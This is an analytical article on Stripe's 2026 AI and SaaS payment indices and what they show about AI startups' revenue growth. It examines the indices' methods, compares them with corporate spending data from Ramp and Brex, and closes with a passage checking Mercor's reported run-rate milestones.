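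According to TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026), the Collisons had already used the phrase in February, when they suggested that the first quarter of 2026 might be the first quarter of the singularity. In April, Patrick Collison said they were being only "a bit tongue in cheek".

The growth figures in the letter are mostly about Stripe's own business. Its net revenue rose 41% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, its free cash flow rose 43%, and its billing product grew 71%. A payment processor's revenue can rise because its customers sell more, it gains customers, or it sells each customer more products. Growth in payment volume would help to separate these causes, but MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe’s “Singularity” and the Divergence from Adyen* (2026) points out that Stripe left it out. Revenue at Adyen, a European rival that had handled about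 as much volume as Stripe until 2024, rose only 21% in the same period after adjusting for exchange rates. So Stripe's 41% doesn't measure the growth of online business as a whole. Stripe told investors that its customers outgrow the economy partly because innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe.

Other data do show a boom in new companies. Americans formed 2.9 million businesses in the first five months of 2026, the strongest start to a year on record, according to a report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More firms more dynamism* (2026). But Tedeschi and colleagues found that applications from businesses likely to hire workers stayed fairly stable over the previous 18 months, even as total applications surged. Much of the boom therefore consists of people going into business alone.

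*The silicon god delusion*, a newsletter from the Financial Times's Alphaville blog, mocks Stripe for announcing a singularity and then discussing little except company formation. It also raises the possibility of "an epidemic of startups without customers". The rising share of businesses that take in $1 million within a year is good evidence against that, at least for the stronger startups, but the 23% fall in the median solo founder's early revenue suggests the worry is more reasonable for the rest.

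## How large is the gap between AI and other software companies in late 2026?

Payments to AI businesses on Stripe roughly doubled in the year to 8 November 2026, while payments to other SaaS businesses rose by a third. In both groups, the typical business grew more slowly than the group's total, but the typical AI business still grew much faster than the typical SaaS business.

These figures come from two weekly indices. Stripe launched its SaaS Index in September, covering about 72,000 businesses a week, and its AI Index in November, covering nearly 20,000. Both follow the same months, so the six years between the groups in Stripe's older comparison are no longer a problem. Tedeschi reports the growth rates, and the doubling times follow from them:

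| Group | Growth over 52 weeks | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI, aggregate | 103% | 1.0 years |
| Other SaaS, aggregate | 33% | 2.4 years |
| AI, median | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Other SaaS, median | 15% | 5.0 years |

SaaS companies' revenue takes about two and a half times as long to double as AI companies' revenue, by either the aggregates or the medians. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth).

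Payments to AI businesses have grown more slowly since the summer. Over the 13 weeks to 8 November, they grew at about 80% a year, down from 140% a few months earlier. The annual rate was 108% over the last 26 weeks and works out at about 98% for the 26 weeks before that, so growth jumped in the summer and then fell to somewhat below its earlier pace. Even at 80% a year, payments would double in about 14 months. Growth at the typical AI business held steady throughout 2026, which suggests that the slowdown came from larger businesses, or from companies joining and leaving Stripe.

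AI businesses in the United States grew fastest, at 104%, followed by those in the UK (83%), the rest of the world (76%), and the European Union (67%). These figures are based on the seller's location, not the buyer's. The worldwide figure is close to the American one, so US businesses probably receive most of the money. Even in the EU, where growth was slowest, AI businesses grew twice as fast as SaaS businesses worldwide.

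### Who counts as an AI business

Stripe counts a business as AI if its core product, such as a coding assistant or image generator, depends on AI. It also includes services built specifically for AI companies. Software identifies these businesses from their websites, with some human checking. An accounting program that adds a chatbot would generally stay in the SaaS group. Stripe counts all of an AI business's payments, including any for products without AI.

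Some SaaS companies also use AI, so the gap is not between software with AI and software without it. Tedeschi looked for signs that SaaS businesses use AI tools with Stripe, such as requests from AI agents. At the start of 2026, these signs were five percentage points more common among businesses that had made their first Stripe charge at least a year earlier than among newer ones. The newer businesses overtook them in April and are now four points ahead. If AI helps the SaaS companies that use it sell more, it raises the SaaS figure and narrows the gap.

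Stripe uses each company's current classification. A software company that relaunched as an AI business in the spring and grew quickly as a result would count as an AI business for the whole year, while one that tried AI, failed and went back to ordinary software would count as SaaS. This could overstate the AI group's performance, though Stripe hasn't published how many companies switched.

### How Stripe calculates the aggregate and the median

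No company can make up more than 5% of the AI index in any week, which stops OpenAI or Anthropic from dominating the result. For example, if one company receives 40% of all payments and doubles that amount over a year while everyone else grows 20%, total payments rise 52%. If that company's weight is only 5%, the rise is 24%. The 103% therefore describes growth across a broader group of businesses, not growth in total spending on AI.

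Stripe then measures growth from one week to the next with a Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of two ratios. Here is an example with three businesses:

| Business | Payments in week 1 | Payments in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $110 |
| B | $50 | $0 |
| C | $0 | $30 |

One ratio covers the businesses that received payments in week 1, which are A and B. Their payments went from $150 to $110, and 110/150 is about 0.73. The other covers the businesses that received payments in week 2, A and C. Theirs went from $100 to $140, and 140/100 is 1.40. The index multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root:

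√(110/150 × 140/100) ≈ 1.013

The aggregate index rises 1.3%. Stripe multiplies the weekly results together, then adjusts for seasonal patterns and smooths out short-term swings.

Many small businesses receive payments in some weeks and none in others. With the geometric mean, if a business disappears one week and returns the next with the same payments, and nothing else changes, the fall and the rise in the index cancel exactly. An ordinary average of the two ratios would make the index drift upwards.

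The median index includes only businesses with payments in both weeks, which excludes B and C. Only A remains, and its ratio is 1.10, so the index rises 10%.

In this example the median grows faster than the aggregate, the opposite of what Stripe found. If C had received $90 instead of $30, the second ratio would be 2.0 and the aggregate index would rise 21%, while the median index would still rise 10%. The aggregate would then be ahead, even though A would still be the largest business and would have grown no faster. The whole difference would come from B leaving and C arriving.

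Tedeschi takes the gap between 103% and 41% as a sign that larger AI businesses are doing better. They may well be, but the two numbers aren't enough to show it. Henry Zhang raised this objection in a comment on the article and asked how much of the recent slowdown came from surviving businesses and how much from turnover. Stripe has not published that breakdown.

Both indices use the method in the AI article's appendix, by which a company joining Stripe raises the index and a company leaving lowers it. Tedeschi, however, writes that these changes do not affect the SaaS index from week to week. If arrivals add 1% to payments each week and departures remove 0.5%, the aggregate index rises about 14% in a year even if no other business grows. Arrivals include companies that switch from another processor, although the cap limits the effect of any single large company.

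Stripe calculates the 41% median by finding the median growth rate for each week and compounding those rates. This is different from the median business's growth over the year, so the figure doesn't mean that half of AI businesses grew by at least 41%. For example, suppose three businesses take turns growing, so that each week one grows 10% and the other two stay flat. The median growth rate is zero every week, so the median index never moves, yet all three businesses grow fivefold in a year.

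These problems affect the gap between the aggregate and the median more than the gap between AI and SaaS, because Stripe calculates both indices the same way. Comparing the medians, 41% and 15%, also avoids the distortion from arrivals. But it leaves out failures, because a business that closes drops out of the data. If AI startups close more often than SaaS companies, they are doing worse than the medians indicate.

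### Why a growth rate is not a time to a milestone

Neither index measures how long a company takes to reach $1 million in revenue. A company with $100,000 in revenue that grew 103% a year would need more than three years to get there, but the leading AI companies in Stripe's 2024 comparison took a median of 11 months from their first sale. The two results are compatible because the 2024 figure describes successful companies in their earliest months, when revenue starts from nothing, while the index combines companies of every age.

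That mixture of ages could account for part of the gap. Suppose that in both industries, companies under three years old grow 150% a year and older ones grow 20%. If the young companies bring in 64% of AI revenue but only 10% of SaaS revenue, AI grows 103% and SaaS grows 33%. These rates match Stripe's data, even though AI and SaaS companies of the same age grow equally fast in this example.

The age difference is probably less extreme, since OpenAI and some other large AI companies have been selling for years. Carey's Atlas study found that solo-founded AI startups had earned almost twice as much as others after two years, so there is a gap even among companies of similar age. But Tedeschi splits only the SaaS index into young and mature businesses. Splitting the AI index the same way would show how much of the gap is due to age.

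### SaaS revenue after the sell-off of early 2026

The SaaS Index began as a response to the "SaaSpocalypse" of early 2026, when investors sold software shares because they feared that AI would take over the work of SaaS products. Software companies had lost nearly $1 trillion in market value by early February, and perhaps as much as $2 trillion weeks later.

SaaS revenue on Stripe grew faster after the sell-off. The index rose 14% from the start of May to the end of December 2025 (an annual rate of about 22%), then 21% in the eight months from January 2026 (about 33%). By September, the index was 4% above its trend from before the sell-off, and software share prices had returned to roughly their earlier level.

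Growth at the typical SaaS business began to slow in late 2025 and stayed slow during the sell-off, then picked up sharply enough to bring the median index back to its earlier trend. Growth at young SaaS businesses, those less than a year past their first Stripe charge, accelerated from mid-2025 and slowed only recently. Growth at mature businesses slowed in late 2025 but has since recovered to about its mid-2025 pace. SaaS revenue is rising too, so AI companies are pulling ahead because they are growing so fast.

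This only partly tests what investors feared, because they were mostly selling shares in large listed companies, whose customers often pay invoices outside Stripe. Share prices also depend on profits many years ahead, and Tedeschi accepts that the damage could still show up in revenue later. Selland (2026), who writes a technology newsletter, argues in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong* that the fear was justified but early. In his view, AI companies will first win customers from personal productivity software, which one person can easily replace. He thinks systems that run a whole company, such as Salesforce and Workday, are safer for now but will probably lose business one task at a time.

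Stripe's marketing is more optimistic. *SaaS platforms are surging despite the SaaSpocalypse* reports that the number of new platform businesses on Stripe rose 182% in a year. That figure counts new businesses and doesn't measure how much established SaaS companies earn.

AI and SaaS can both grow if most AI spending comes from outside software budgets. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that large companies will spend $176.8 billion on AI in 2026, up from $33 billion in 2025. Only 22% of the 2026 total came from software budgets, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). That would still be about $39 billion that might otherwise have gone to other software. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software Budgets* reports a shift from other software to AI, using data from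 Zip, which sells purchasing software. AI providers accounted for 8% of spending by Zip's customers.

### What customers' spending shows

Data from Ramp and Brex, which issue corporate cards and pay bills for businesses, provide a useful check on Stripe's data. Stripe records payments that software companies receive through it, while Ramp and Brex record payments that their customers make, including many bills paid by bank transfer outside Stripe.

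Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) covers more than 50,000 businesses and compares new and established suppliers of the same kind of software. It measures adoption over the year to spring 2026, where adoption is the share of buyers in a category who pay a given supplier.

| Type of software | Average change in adoption, AI-native or newer suppliers | Average change, established suppliers | Established suppliers' share of spending |
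|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +5.3 points | −0.3 points | Over 70% |
| Business intelligence | +5 points | −1.3 points | Almost 83% |
| Product analytics | +17 points | −4.5 points | Over 70% |

The newer companies are gaining customers much faster, which fits Stripe's results, but most of the money still goes to the older ones. A small company can double its sales without taking much from a large one.

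Brex's data also show AI companies growing fastest. In *Top 25 fastest-growing startups of summer 2026*, Marwaha (2026) ranks software suppliers by the spending of more than 35,000 Brex customers. Of the 25, 14 sell infrastructure for building AI products and another six sell AI products. Garfinkle (2025) reported in *As AI investors fret over ROI, these startups attracted serious cash* that Brex customers' spending on Cursor rose 1,000% in 2025 and their spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose 1,500%.

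Like a top 100, a list of the fastest growers can't show how the average AI company compares with the average SaaS company. Brex also gives extra weight to recent months and excludes public companies and any company worth more than $30 billion or with over $1 billion in ARR, which removes OpenAI and Anthropic. Its data omit large computing contracts that companies pay by invoice outside Brex. The autumn edition, *The 25 fastest-growing software vendors in fall 2026, according to Brex data*, which KIRO 7 (2026) republished, also describes trends in numbers of companies rather than dollars.

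Ramp's customers are not typical either. TechInformed reports that 56% of them paid for AI in July, while 22% of businesses in a US Census Bureau survey said they used it. The questions differ, but Ramp acknowledges that its customers are keener on technology than most. Among those paying for AI, the median venture-backed company spent $76 per employee a month, compared with $7 at companies owned by private equity firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's adoption figures leave out free tools and AI features inside other software. Companies in Stripe's SaaS group sell many of those features.

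Ramp's data also show AI spending slowing, and more sharply than Stripe's do. Ramp's lead economist reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) that AI spending rose only 1.65% in October. At that rate, spending would grow about 22% in a year, compared with 80% at Stripe's pace, or about 5% a month. One month is a short period to judge by, and the two measures cover different customers, since Ramp's covers American businesses while Stripe's AI companies also sell to consumers and abroad. Ramp's total also depends heavily on a few buyers, with 1% of businesses accounting for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

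Those buyers cut back briefly in the summer. Median monthly spending among the top 1% fell from $9,873 per employee in July to $8,568 in August, and was still below its July peak in September. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) linked the dip to slower growth at Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. Spending by the top 1% then reached a new high of about $10,200 per employee in October.

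Falling prices explain much of the slowdown. AI developers usually charge businesses by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the price Ramp's customers paid for tokens had fallen 41% since March. Between late September and late October, businesses that use Ramp's tool for tracking token costs bought 37% more tokens but spent only 9% more, according to Ramp (2026). However, in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, Kharazian (2026) points to growing demand for image and video generation, which costs more than coding or text and could push spending back up.

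## Why do AI companies reach revenue milestones sooner?

Customers are spending much more on AI products each year, and many AI companies charge more as customers use more. These two causes probably explain more of AI companies' lead over SaaS companies than building products faster and selling worldwide, which Stripe also promotes as causes. An unknown part of the lead comes from less flattering sources, such as AI companies buying from one another.

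Most of the evidence describes companies that have already succeeded. In Stripe's 2026 talk, Josebachvili listed four habits of the top AI companies: they build faster, sell globally from the start, rethink their pricing and sell to large companies early. Companies that failed may have had the same habits. Rama (2026) found in *Europe vs the US* that only about 0.5% of the US companies selling AI applications on Stripe take in more than $1 million within 12 months of signing up.

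### Faster building

AI coding tools let a small team put a product on sale in weeks and improve it while customers are paying for it. Josebachvili said that founders who build on platforms such as Replit and Vercel now find their first paying customer less than six weeks after the original idea, and that each month's new founders are faster than the previous month's. She didn't explain how Stripe dates the idea, or whether the figure leaves out founders who never sell anything.

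A quicker first sale can't explain Stripe's 2024 comparison, because that comparison measures time from the first sale. The timing of agentic coding tools, which write and test code with little supervision, doesn't fit either. Stripe drew up its list of AI companies in July 2024, and Josebachvili said that iOS app releases were still declining that year and jumped only after those tools arrived.

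AI can also help a company after its first sale, and here there is experimental evidence. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, studied 515 startups, all of which received AI tools, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other firms had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice. The first group became 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue, with the largest gains among the top earners. One startup went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during the ten-week programme, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

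This is good evidence that knowing where to use AI raises a startup's revenue. It doesn't measure the effect of having coding tools, since both groups had them.

*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed about 95,000 US startups founded before ChatGPT and compared those whose employees did more work that AI could take over with those whose employees did less. After ChatGPT's release, the startups with more of this work increased their code contributions on GitHub by 64% and became 20% more likely to have sales in the top quarter. The 64% may describe a startup where AI could take over every task, as the study's main employment figure does. If so, the increase in code contributions would be about 20% at the average startup, where AI could take over 31% of tasks.

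The gains didn't depend on switching to AI products, so SaaS startups can benefit too. Faster building therefore helps explain why recent startups outpace those of 2018, but it doesn't explain well why AI companies outpace SaaS companies in the same months, unless AI companies use the tools much more.

More people also start companies when products are cheaper to build. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) estimates that startup formation rose 20% more in industries highly exposed to generative AI than in others. When there are more companies, the fastest ones reach revenue milestones sooner, but an increase of this size makes little difference. In the earlier example of two industries, if the larger one had 20% more companies, its fastest 100 would reach $1 million only about 4% sooner.

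### Selling abroad from the start

A SaaS company typically established itself at home, then opened an office in London or Dublin. An AI company that sells from a website can take payments from most of the world as soon as it launches, without hiring anyone abroad. Josebachvili compared the fastest-growing SaaS companies of "a few years ago" with AI companies in 2025:

| | SaaS companies | AI companies |
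|---|---|---|
| Countries with customers in year 1 | 25 | 42 |
| Countries with customers by year 3 | 50 | 120 |

She added that the top AI companies earn 48% of their revenue outside their home market, up from 33% three years before.

According to Tiwari, the figures of 120 countries and 48% describe the 100 largest AI companies by revenue. A company that large is likely to have customers in many countries, whatever made it grow. Manus, which makes an AI agent, was taking payments from more than 200 countries and territories a month after it went viral, so in its case the demand came first. Among solo-founded businesses, the top 10% earn 51% of their revenue abroad and the median tier only 2%, according to Washinmura's *Stripe Announces New Startup Trends* (2026). This could mean that foreign sales make businesses successful or that successful businesses attract foreign customers.

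Even if foreign sales are entirely a cause of faster growth, their effect is modest. If home sales stay the same, raising the foreign share from 33% to 48% increases total revenue by 29%. A company that triples its revenue every year grows that much in less than three months, while the AI companies' lead at $5 million was 13 months. This estimate is rough because the 33% seems to describe earlier AI companies, and Stripe gave no foreign share for SaaS companies.

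AI companies' home markets are also growing quickly. Spending on AI through Stripe grew 91% in a year in the United States, so an American AI company could have grown quickly without foreign customers. The median growth across the 35 markets that Tiwari examined was nearly 100%.

Stripe has better evidence that local payment methods and local pricing, both of which it sells tools for, increase foreign sales. When Gamma, which makes slides and websites with AI, began accepting India's UPI payments, its revenue there rose 22%. Josebachvili said that local pricing raises cross-border revenue by 18%, which would add about 9% to total revenue for a company that earns 48% of it abroad.

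### Seats, credits and hybrid plans

Seat pricing charges a customer a fixed amount for each user, while usage pricing bases the bill on how much work the software does. Many AI companies sell credits, which customers buy in advance and spend on tasks. Harder tasks require more credits. A hybrid plan combines a subscription with charges for extra use.

The difference matters for AI because one employee can start agents that perform thousands of actions in the background, as PYMNTS's *Stripe Thinks the Subscription Model Needs a Usage-Based Upgrade* explains. For example, a customer's 20 users might give an AI product 6,000 tasks a month at first and 60,000 a month a year later.

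| Pricing | Monthly bill at 6,000 tasks | Monthly bill at 60,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seats: $30 per user | $600 | $600 |
| Usage: 10 cents per task | $600 | $6,000 |
| Hybrid: $500 for the first 4,000 tasks, then 5 cents each | $600 | $3,300 |

The company needs 14 such customers to pass a $1 million run rate with usage pricing, compared with 139 with seat pricing. Seat pricing may also lose the company money. If each task costs it 4 cents in computing, the heavier use costs it $2,400 a month, four times the $600 the customer pays.

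Usage pricing is common among successful AI companies. Two in three companies in the Forbes AI 50 use it in some form, and most of those have hybrid plans, according to Josebachvili. In a survey cited in Stripe's *Pricing AI products*, 56% of AI company leaders reported hybrid pricing and 38% pure usage pricing. But these figures don't show whether AI companies that charge by usage grow faster than those that don't. Replit grew much faster after it added credits to its subscriptions, but it had also rebuilt its product around AI agents, so nobody can separate the two effects.

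SaaS companies are changing their pricing too. In Growth Unhinged's survey *2025 state of b2b monetization*, hybrid pricing rose from 27% to 41% in 12 months, while seat pricing fell from 21% to 15%. Only 14% of respondents called their company AI-native. Companies with many subscribers may hesitate to switch for fear of "cannibalizing" predictable ARR, according to Stripe's *Five monetization trends from global pricing leaders*. A new AI company has no subscription revenue to protect, but this part of its advantage should shrink as more SaaS companies switch.

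Heavier use doesn't always raise revenue in proportion, because the price of each task can fall, as token prices did for Ramp's customers.

### Consumers who spend more

The heaviest buyers of AI products through Link, those at the 90th percentile, spend more than about nine in ten buyers. Their spending rose from $140 to $371 a month in a year. Hill reports in *What Link data tells us about AI spending* that this group's spending took 22 months to rise from $84 to $183 a month, then only three more, from December 2025 to March 2026, to reach $359. Median spending rose from $60 to $72 in those three months.

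A company reaches a revenue milestone sooner when each customer spends more. At $10 a month, which McKenzie gives as the usual price for consumer software, a company needs about 8,300 subscribers for a $1 million run rate. At $100 a month, it needs about 830. The Link figures cover everything a person spends on AI, so several companies may share the $72 or the $371.

Hill said at Stripe's conference that the heaviest buyers pay for several subscriptions, including the large AI developers' "pro" plans for coding. Spending on platforms for building apps has risen fivefold since January 2025. He described the buyers as individuals, not businesses, but a solo founder who pays for Replit with a personal card would also look like an individual. Some of this consumer spending probably goes toward starting businesses.

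The increase in what people spend on AI is strong evidence that demand is driving the more recent growth. However, the sharpest increase came too late to affect the 2024 and 2025 comparisons, and Stripe has published no matching figures for SaaS spending in 2018. Spending on AI may keep rising, because about half of consumers in the US and Europe use AI and only a tiny fraction of that use is paid, according to Rama.

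### Earlier sales to large companies

Software companies that began with individual customers usually waited years before building a team to sell to large companies. Stripe was more than a decade old when it appointed its first head of enterprise product, about three years before the 2026 talk. Cursor started selling to individual developers in 2023 and built a large corporate business within a couple of years.

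A $100,000 annual contract brings in about as much a year as 833 subscribers paying $10 a month. AI companies can also win such contracts sooner if the customer's employees already know the product. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, said in the talk that managers who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over the holidays wanted to bring it to work.

These are only anecdotes, though, and a company that is already growing quickly can more easily afford a sales team. Early corporate sales also do little to explain Stripe's measurements, because many payments from those sales don't go through Stripe.

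### AI companies as one another's customers

An AI company's revenue often includes money from another AI company. Mercor, for example, sells mainly to AI laboratories. Suppose customers pay an app builder $100, the app builder pays a marketplace for AI models $50, and the marketplace pays the model's developer $47. The three companies report a total of $197 in revenue, although customers outside the industry spent only $100.

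This double counting raises the level of revenue, but it raises growth only if companies' purchases from each other grow faster than outside customers' spending. If outside spending rises from $100 to $150, and the two payments between companies double from $50 to $100 and from $47 to $94, reported revenue rises 75%, compared with 50% for outside spending.

Tedeschi includes suppliers to AI companies in the AI Index but doesn't split payments by type of buyer, so the index can't show how much growth comes from sales to AI companies. Brex's ranking suggests that these sales matter among the fastest growers, since 14 of its top 25 sell infrastructure for building AI products, but ordinary businesses buy that infrastructure too. Axios reports that Stripe acquired OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, for more than $8 billion, which gives Stripe a direct stake in this trade.

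Plenty of demand does come from outside the industry. *Business AI adoption flatlines* (Ramp, 2025) reports that 45% of American businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in November 2025. That figure doesn't measure how much they spent, and a few heavy buyers account for most spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The Link data allow a rough estimate of consumer spending. If all 14 million consumers who bought AI through Link did so every month, and half of them spent at least $72 a month and a tenth at least $359, they spent at least $11 billion a year. The total would be lower if many bought only occasionally.

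AI companies pass other revenue on to model providers. A coding assistant that pays Anthropic for each request counts the customer's whole payment as revenue. In the earlier example, an AI company needed 1.5 times a SaaS company's revenue to have as much left after such costs. A company that triples its revenue each year takes about 4.4 months to grow by half. Adjusting for these costs would therefore eliminate the AI companies' four-month lead at $1 million, but only a third of their lead at $5 million. The leaders probably grow faster, which would make the effect smaller.

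### Trial budgets and venture money

Many large companies have set aside money to experiment with AI. A customer that pays $50,000 for a three-month trial adds $200,000 to the seller's run rate. Five such trials therefore produce a $1 million run rate from $250,000 in sales, even if every customer then leaves.

*Harnessing Enterprise Value* (Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami, 2026), a survey of 150 corporate decision-makers for the venture capital firm Madrona, found that trials are very common but that moving AI products from experiment to regular use is difficult. Trial budgets are therefore a plausible cause of fast early revenue, but the survey doesn't show how much revenue they provide. Menlo Ventures' estimate that only 22% of large companies' AI spending comes from software budgets doesn't show this either, because the other 78% isn't necessarily for trials.

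Venture capital can speed up sales by paying for discounts. A startup that charges $20 for a service that costs $40 to provide will attract more customers than one that charges $40, while investors cover the loss. Financing can increase growth. In a randomized study by Stripe, businesses that accepted its financing grew 27 percentage points faster over the next year than similar businesses without it, according to a16z's *Still increasing the GDP of the internet*. But that financing came from Stripe, not venture capitalists, and went mostly to small businesses, and the result doesn't show how they spent it.

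Some AI companies have grown quickly without outside capital. Midjourney, which generates images, reached $500 million in ARR in under three years without raising any, according to Contrary Research. In the experiment with 515 startups, the group that earned 1.9 times as much revenue also wanted 39.5% less outside investment. When fast-growing companies do have venture funding, their growth may have attracted it.

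Venture capital is a more plausible cause in Rama's comparison of the US and Europe. European AI companies can use the same coding tools, pricing and worldwide market as American ones, and they are about as likely to reach $100,000 in revenue. But American companies are more than twice as likely to pass $1 million within 12 months. Easier access to venture capital or a larger home market could explain that gap, and Rama's figures don't separate their effects.

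## Does Mercor's growth show what Stripe's data show?

Mercor was one of the most widely reported growth stories of July 2026. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced that its run rate had passed $2 billion. Mercor reached early revenue milestones much sooner than the leading SaaS companies in Stripe's comparison, but it took about as long to reach $30 million as the typical leading AI company in Stripe's data. The growth that made it famous came later. Mercor also sells people's work, not software, and keeps only about a third of what it bills.

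### What Mercor sells

AI developers pay Mercor for the work of doctors, lawyers, bankers, programmers and other experts, who help train and test models. According to Contrary Research, some experts rank a model's answers to the same question, and training then steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Others write ideal answers for the model to imitate, or rubrics, which list criteria for grading an answer.

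Experts also write tasks for AI agents to practise on. An agent tries a task many times, and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. Foody (2026), in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, divides a training environment into three parts: the software the agent uses, the tasks, and the verifiers that check whether it succeeded. An accountant might write a task such as finding an error in a company's books, along with the checks that decide whether the agent found it.

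Mercor began in January 2023 as a recruiting business that matched engineers in India with American startups. Its first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor kept roughly 30%. It still earns most of its money in a similar way. Contrary Research reports that Mercor pays experts an average of $85 an hour and charges clients a markup, which was about 35% in early 2024. At that markup, a client would pay about $115 for an $85 hour of work, and Mercor would keep about $30, or 26%.

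### When Mercor passed each milestone

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in its profile *Mercor* that the company's run rate rose from $1 million at the end of 2023 to an estimated $3 billion at the end of October 2026. AllMind AI gives figures for early 2025, and *AI初创公司收入加速狂飙 最快4个月ARR翻倍* (2026), a round-up of fast-growing startups by the Chinese financial site 中财网, gives later ones.

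| Date | Run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $1 million | Sacra |
| End of 2024 | $34.6 million | Sacra |
| February 2025 | $75 million | AllMind AI |
| March 2025 | $100 million | AllMind AI |
| September 2025 | $500 million | 中财网 |
| Early 2026 (disputed) | $1 billion | 中财网 |
| June 2026 | $2 billion | 中财网 |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion (estimate) | Sacra |

Reports disagree about when Mercor's run rate passed $1 billion. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) puts it in September 2025, citing a person familiar with the company. Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* cites Forbes but gives the date as "earlier this year", meaning 2026. Foody says the run rate doubled to $2 billion in four months, which implies that it reached $1 billion in February 2026. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune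 after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) repeats his account but also says the run rate was $1 billion "last year".

Mercor's finances make February much more likely. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Its 2025 revenue was therefore about $361 million. A run rate of $1 billion means $83.3 million a month, so September to December would have brought in $333 million, leaving only $28 million for the first eight months of the year. But Mercor was already earning more than $8 million a month in March, which adds up to at least $50 million by the end of August.

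The lower figure for September, $500 million, fits better. If annualized revenue grew steadily from $100 million in March to $500 million in September, and then to Sacra's estimate of $760 million at the end of the year, revenue for 2025 would be about $330 million. Forbes's source may have annualized one unusually good month.

Foody told Fortune that Mercor's growth from $1 million to $2 billion in 24 months was "the fastest growth trajectory ever". Counting back 24 months from June 2026 gives a start of June 2024. But according to The Information, Foody said in early 2025 that Mercor had gone from $1 million to $100 million in 11 months, which puts the start at around April 2024. If Sacra is right that Mercor was already at $1 million at the end of 2023, growing from there to $2 billion took 30 months. The 24 months seem to start when growth took off rather than when Mercor first reached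 $1 million. By its announced figures, Cursor grew about as fast, reaching $2 billion in little more than two years.

### The news of July 2026

On 9 July, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a New York startup. The same day, Bloomberg reported that Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). Nieva (2026) reported in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* that the company wanted to raise $500 million and expected to complete the deal that month.

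Deeptune builds copies of workplace software, such as spreadsheets and Salesforce, where agents can practise without touching real data. Mercor was already a customer, and Foody had put his own money into Deeptune's $43 million funding round in March. He told Fortune that a later purchase was "in a lot of ways the main motivation". According to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*, public reporting has not established whether Mercor's board reviewed his stake before the deal.

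Acquisitions can raise a company's run rate by adding the acquired company's sales. Mercor bought Deeptune too late to affect the $2 billion in June. It also bought Sepal AI, which makes training data and environments, in February, according to Orrick's *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026). That was about when the four months of doubling began. Both companies were probably small beside Mercor, so they are unlikely to explain much of its growth.

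The round-up by 中财网 came closest to Stripe's claim. It listed Mercor with Anthropic and two sellers of business software, Sierra and Glean, as startups that were taking less time to reach each new milestone. This compares each company with its own past, not with SaaS companies, and a company can reach milestones faster even as its growth rate falls. Glean took nine months to go from $100 million to $200 million in ARR and six to reach $300 million, but the second step was an increase of only 50%, so its monthly growth rate fell from about 8% to 7%. Mercor's growth rate did rise, since it took about five months to double from $500 million and four to double again.

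### How much of the $2 billion Mercor keeps

Mercor's $2 billion is gross revenue. The Next Web reports that Mercor's experts receive 60 to 70% of what it bills, so its net revenue is $600 million to $800 million a year. A valuation of $20 billion is 10 times gross revenue but 25 to 33 times net revenue.

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, gives more exact figures for Mercor's gross margin, about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At 33%, Mercor makes $660 million in gross profit on $2 billion in revenue. A SaaS company with a 90% margin would need only about $730 million in revenue to make the same gross profit.

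The amount Mercor keeps has grown faster than its headline revenue because its margin rose. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, its headline revenue run rate rose about 2.6-fold, from $760 million to $2 billion. If the margin was 27% at the start, the amount Mercor keeps rose about 3.2-fold, from $205 million to $660 million a year.

Even so, Mercor can't grow the way a SaaS company does, by serving another thousand subscribers with the same program. It has to find and pay people for more hours of work. If two-thirds of the $614 million went to experts at an average of $85 an hour, they worked about 4.8 million hours in six months, the equivalent of about 4,600 people working full time.

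The revenue that Mercor booked provides a second test of the $2 billion. Suppose its revenue grew by the same percentage every month, from a run rate of $1 billion in February to $2 billion in June, and had grown at that rate in January too. Its monthly revenue from January to June, in millions of dollars, would be:

70 + 83 + 99 + 118 + 140 + 167 = 677

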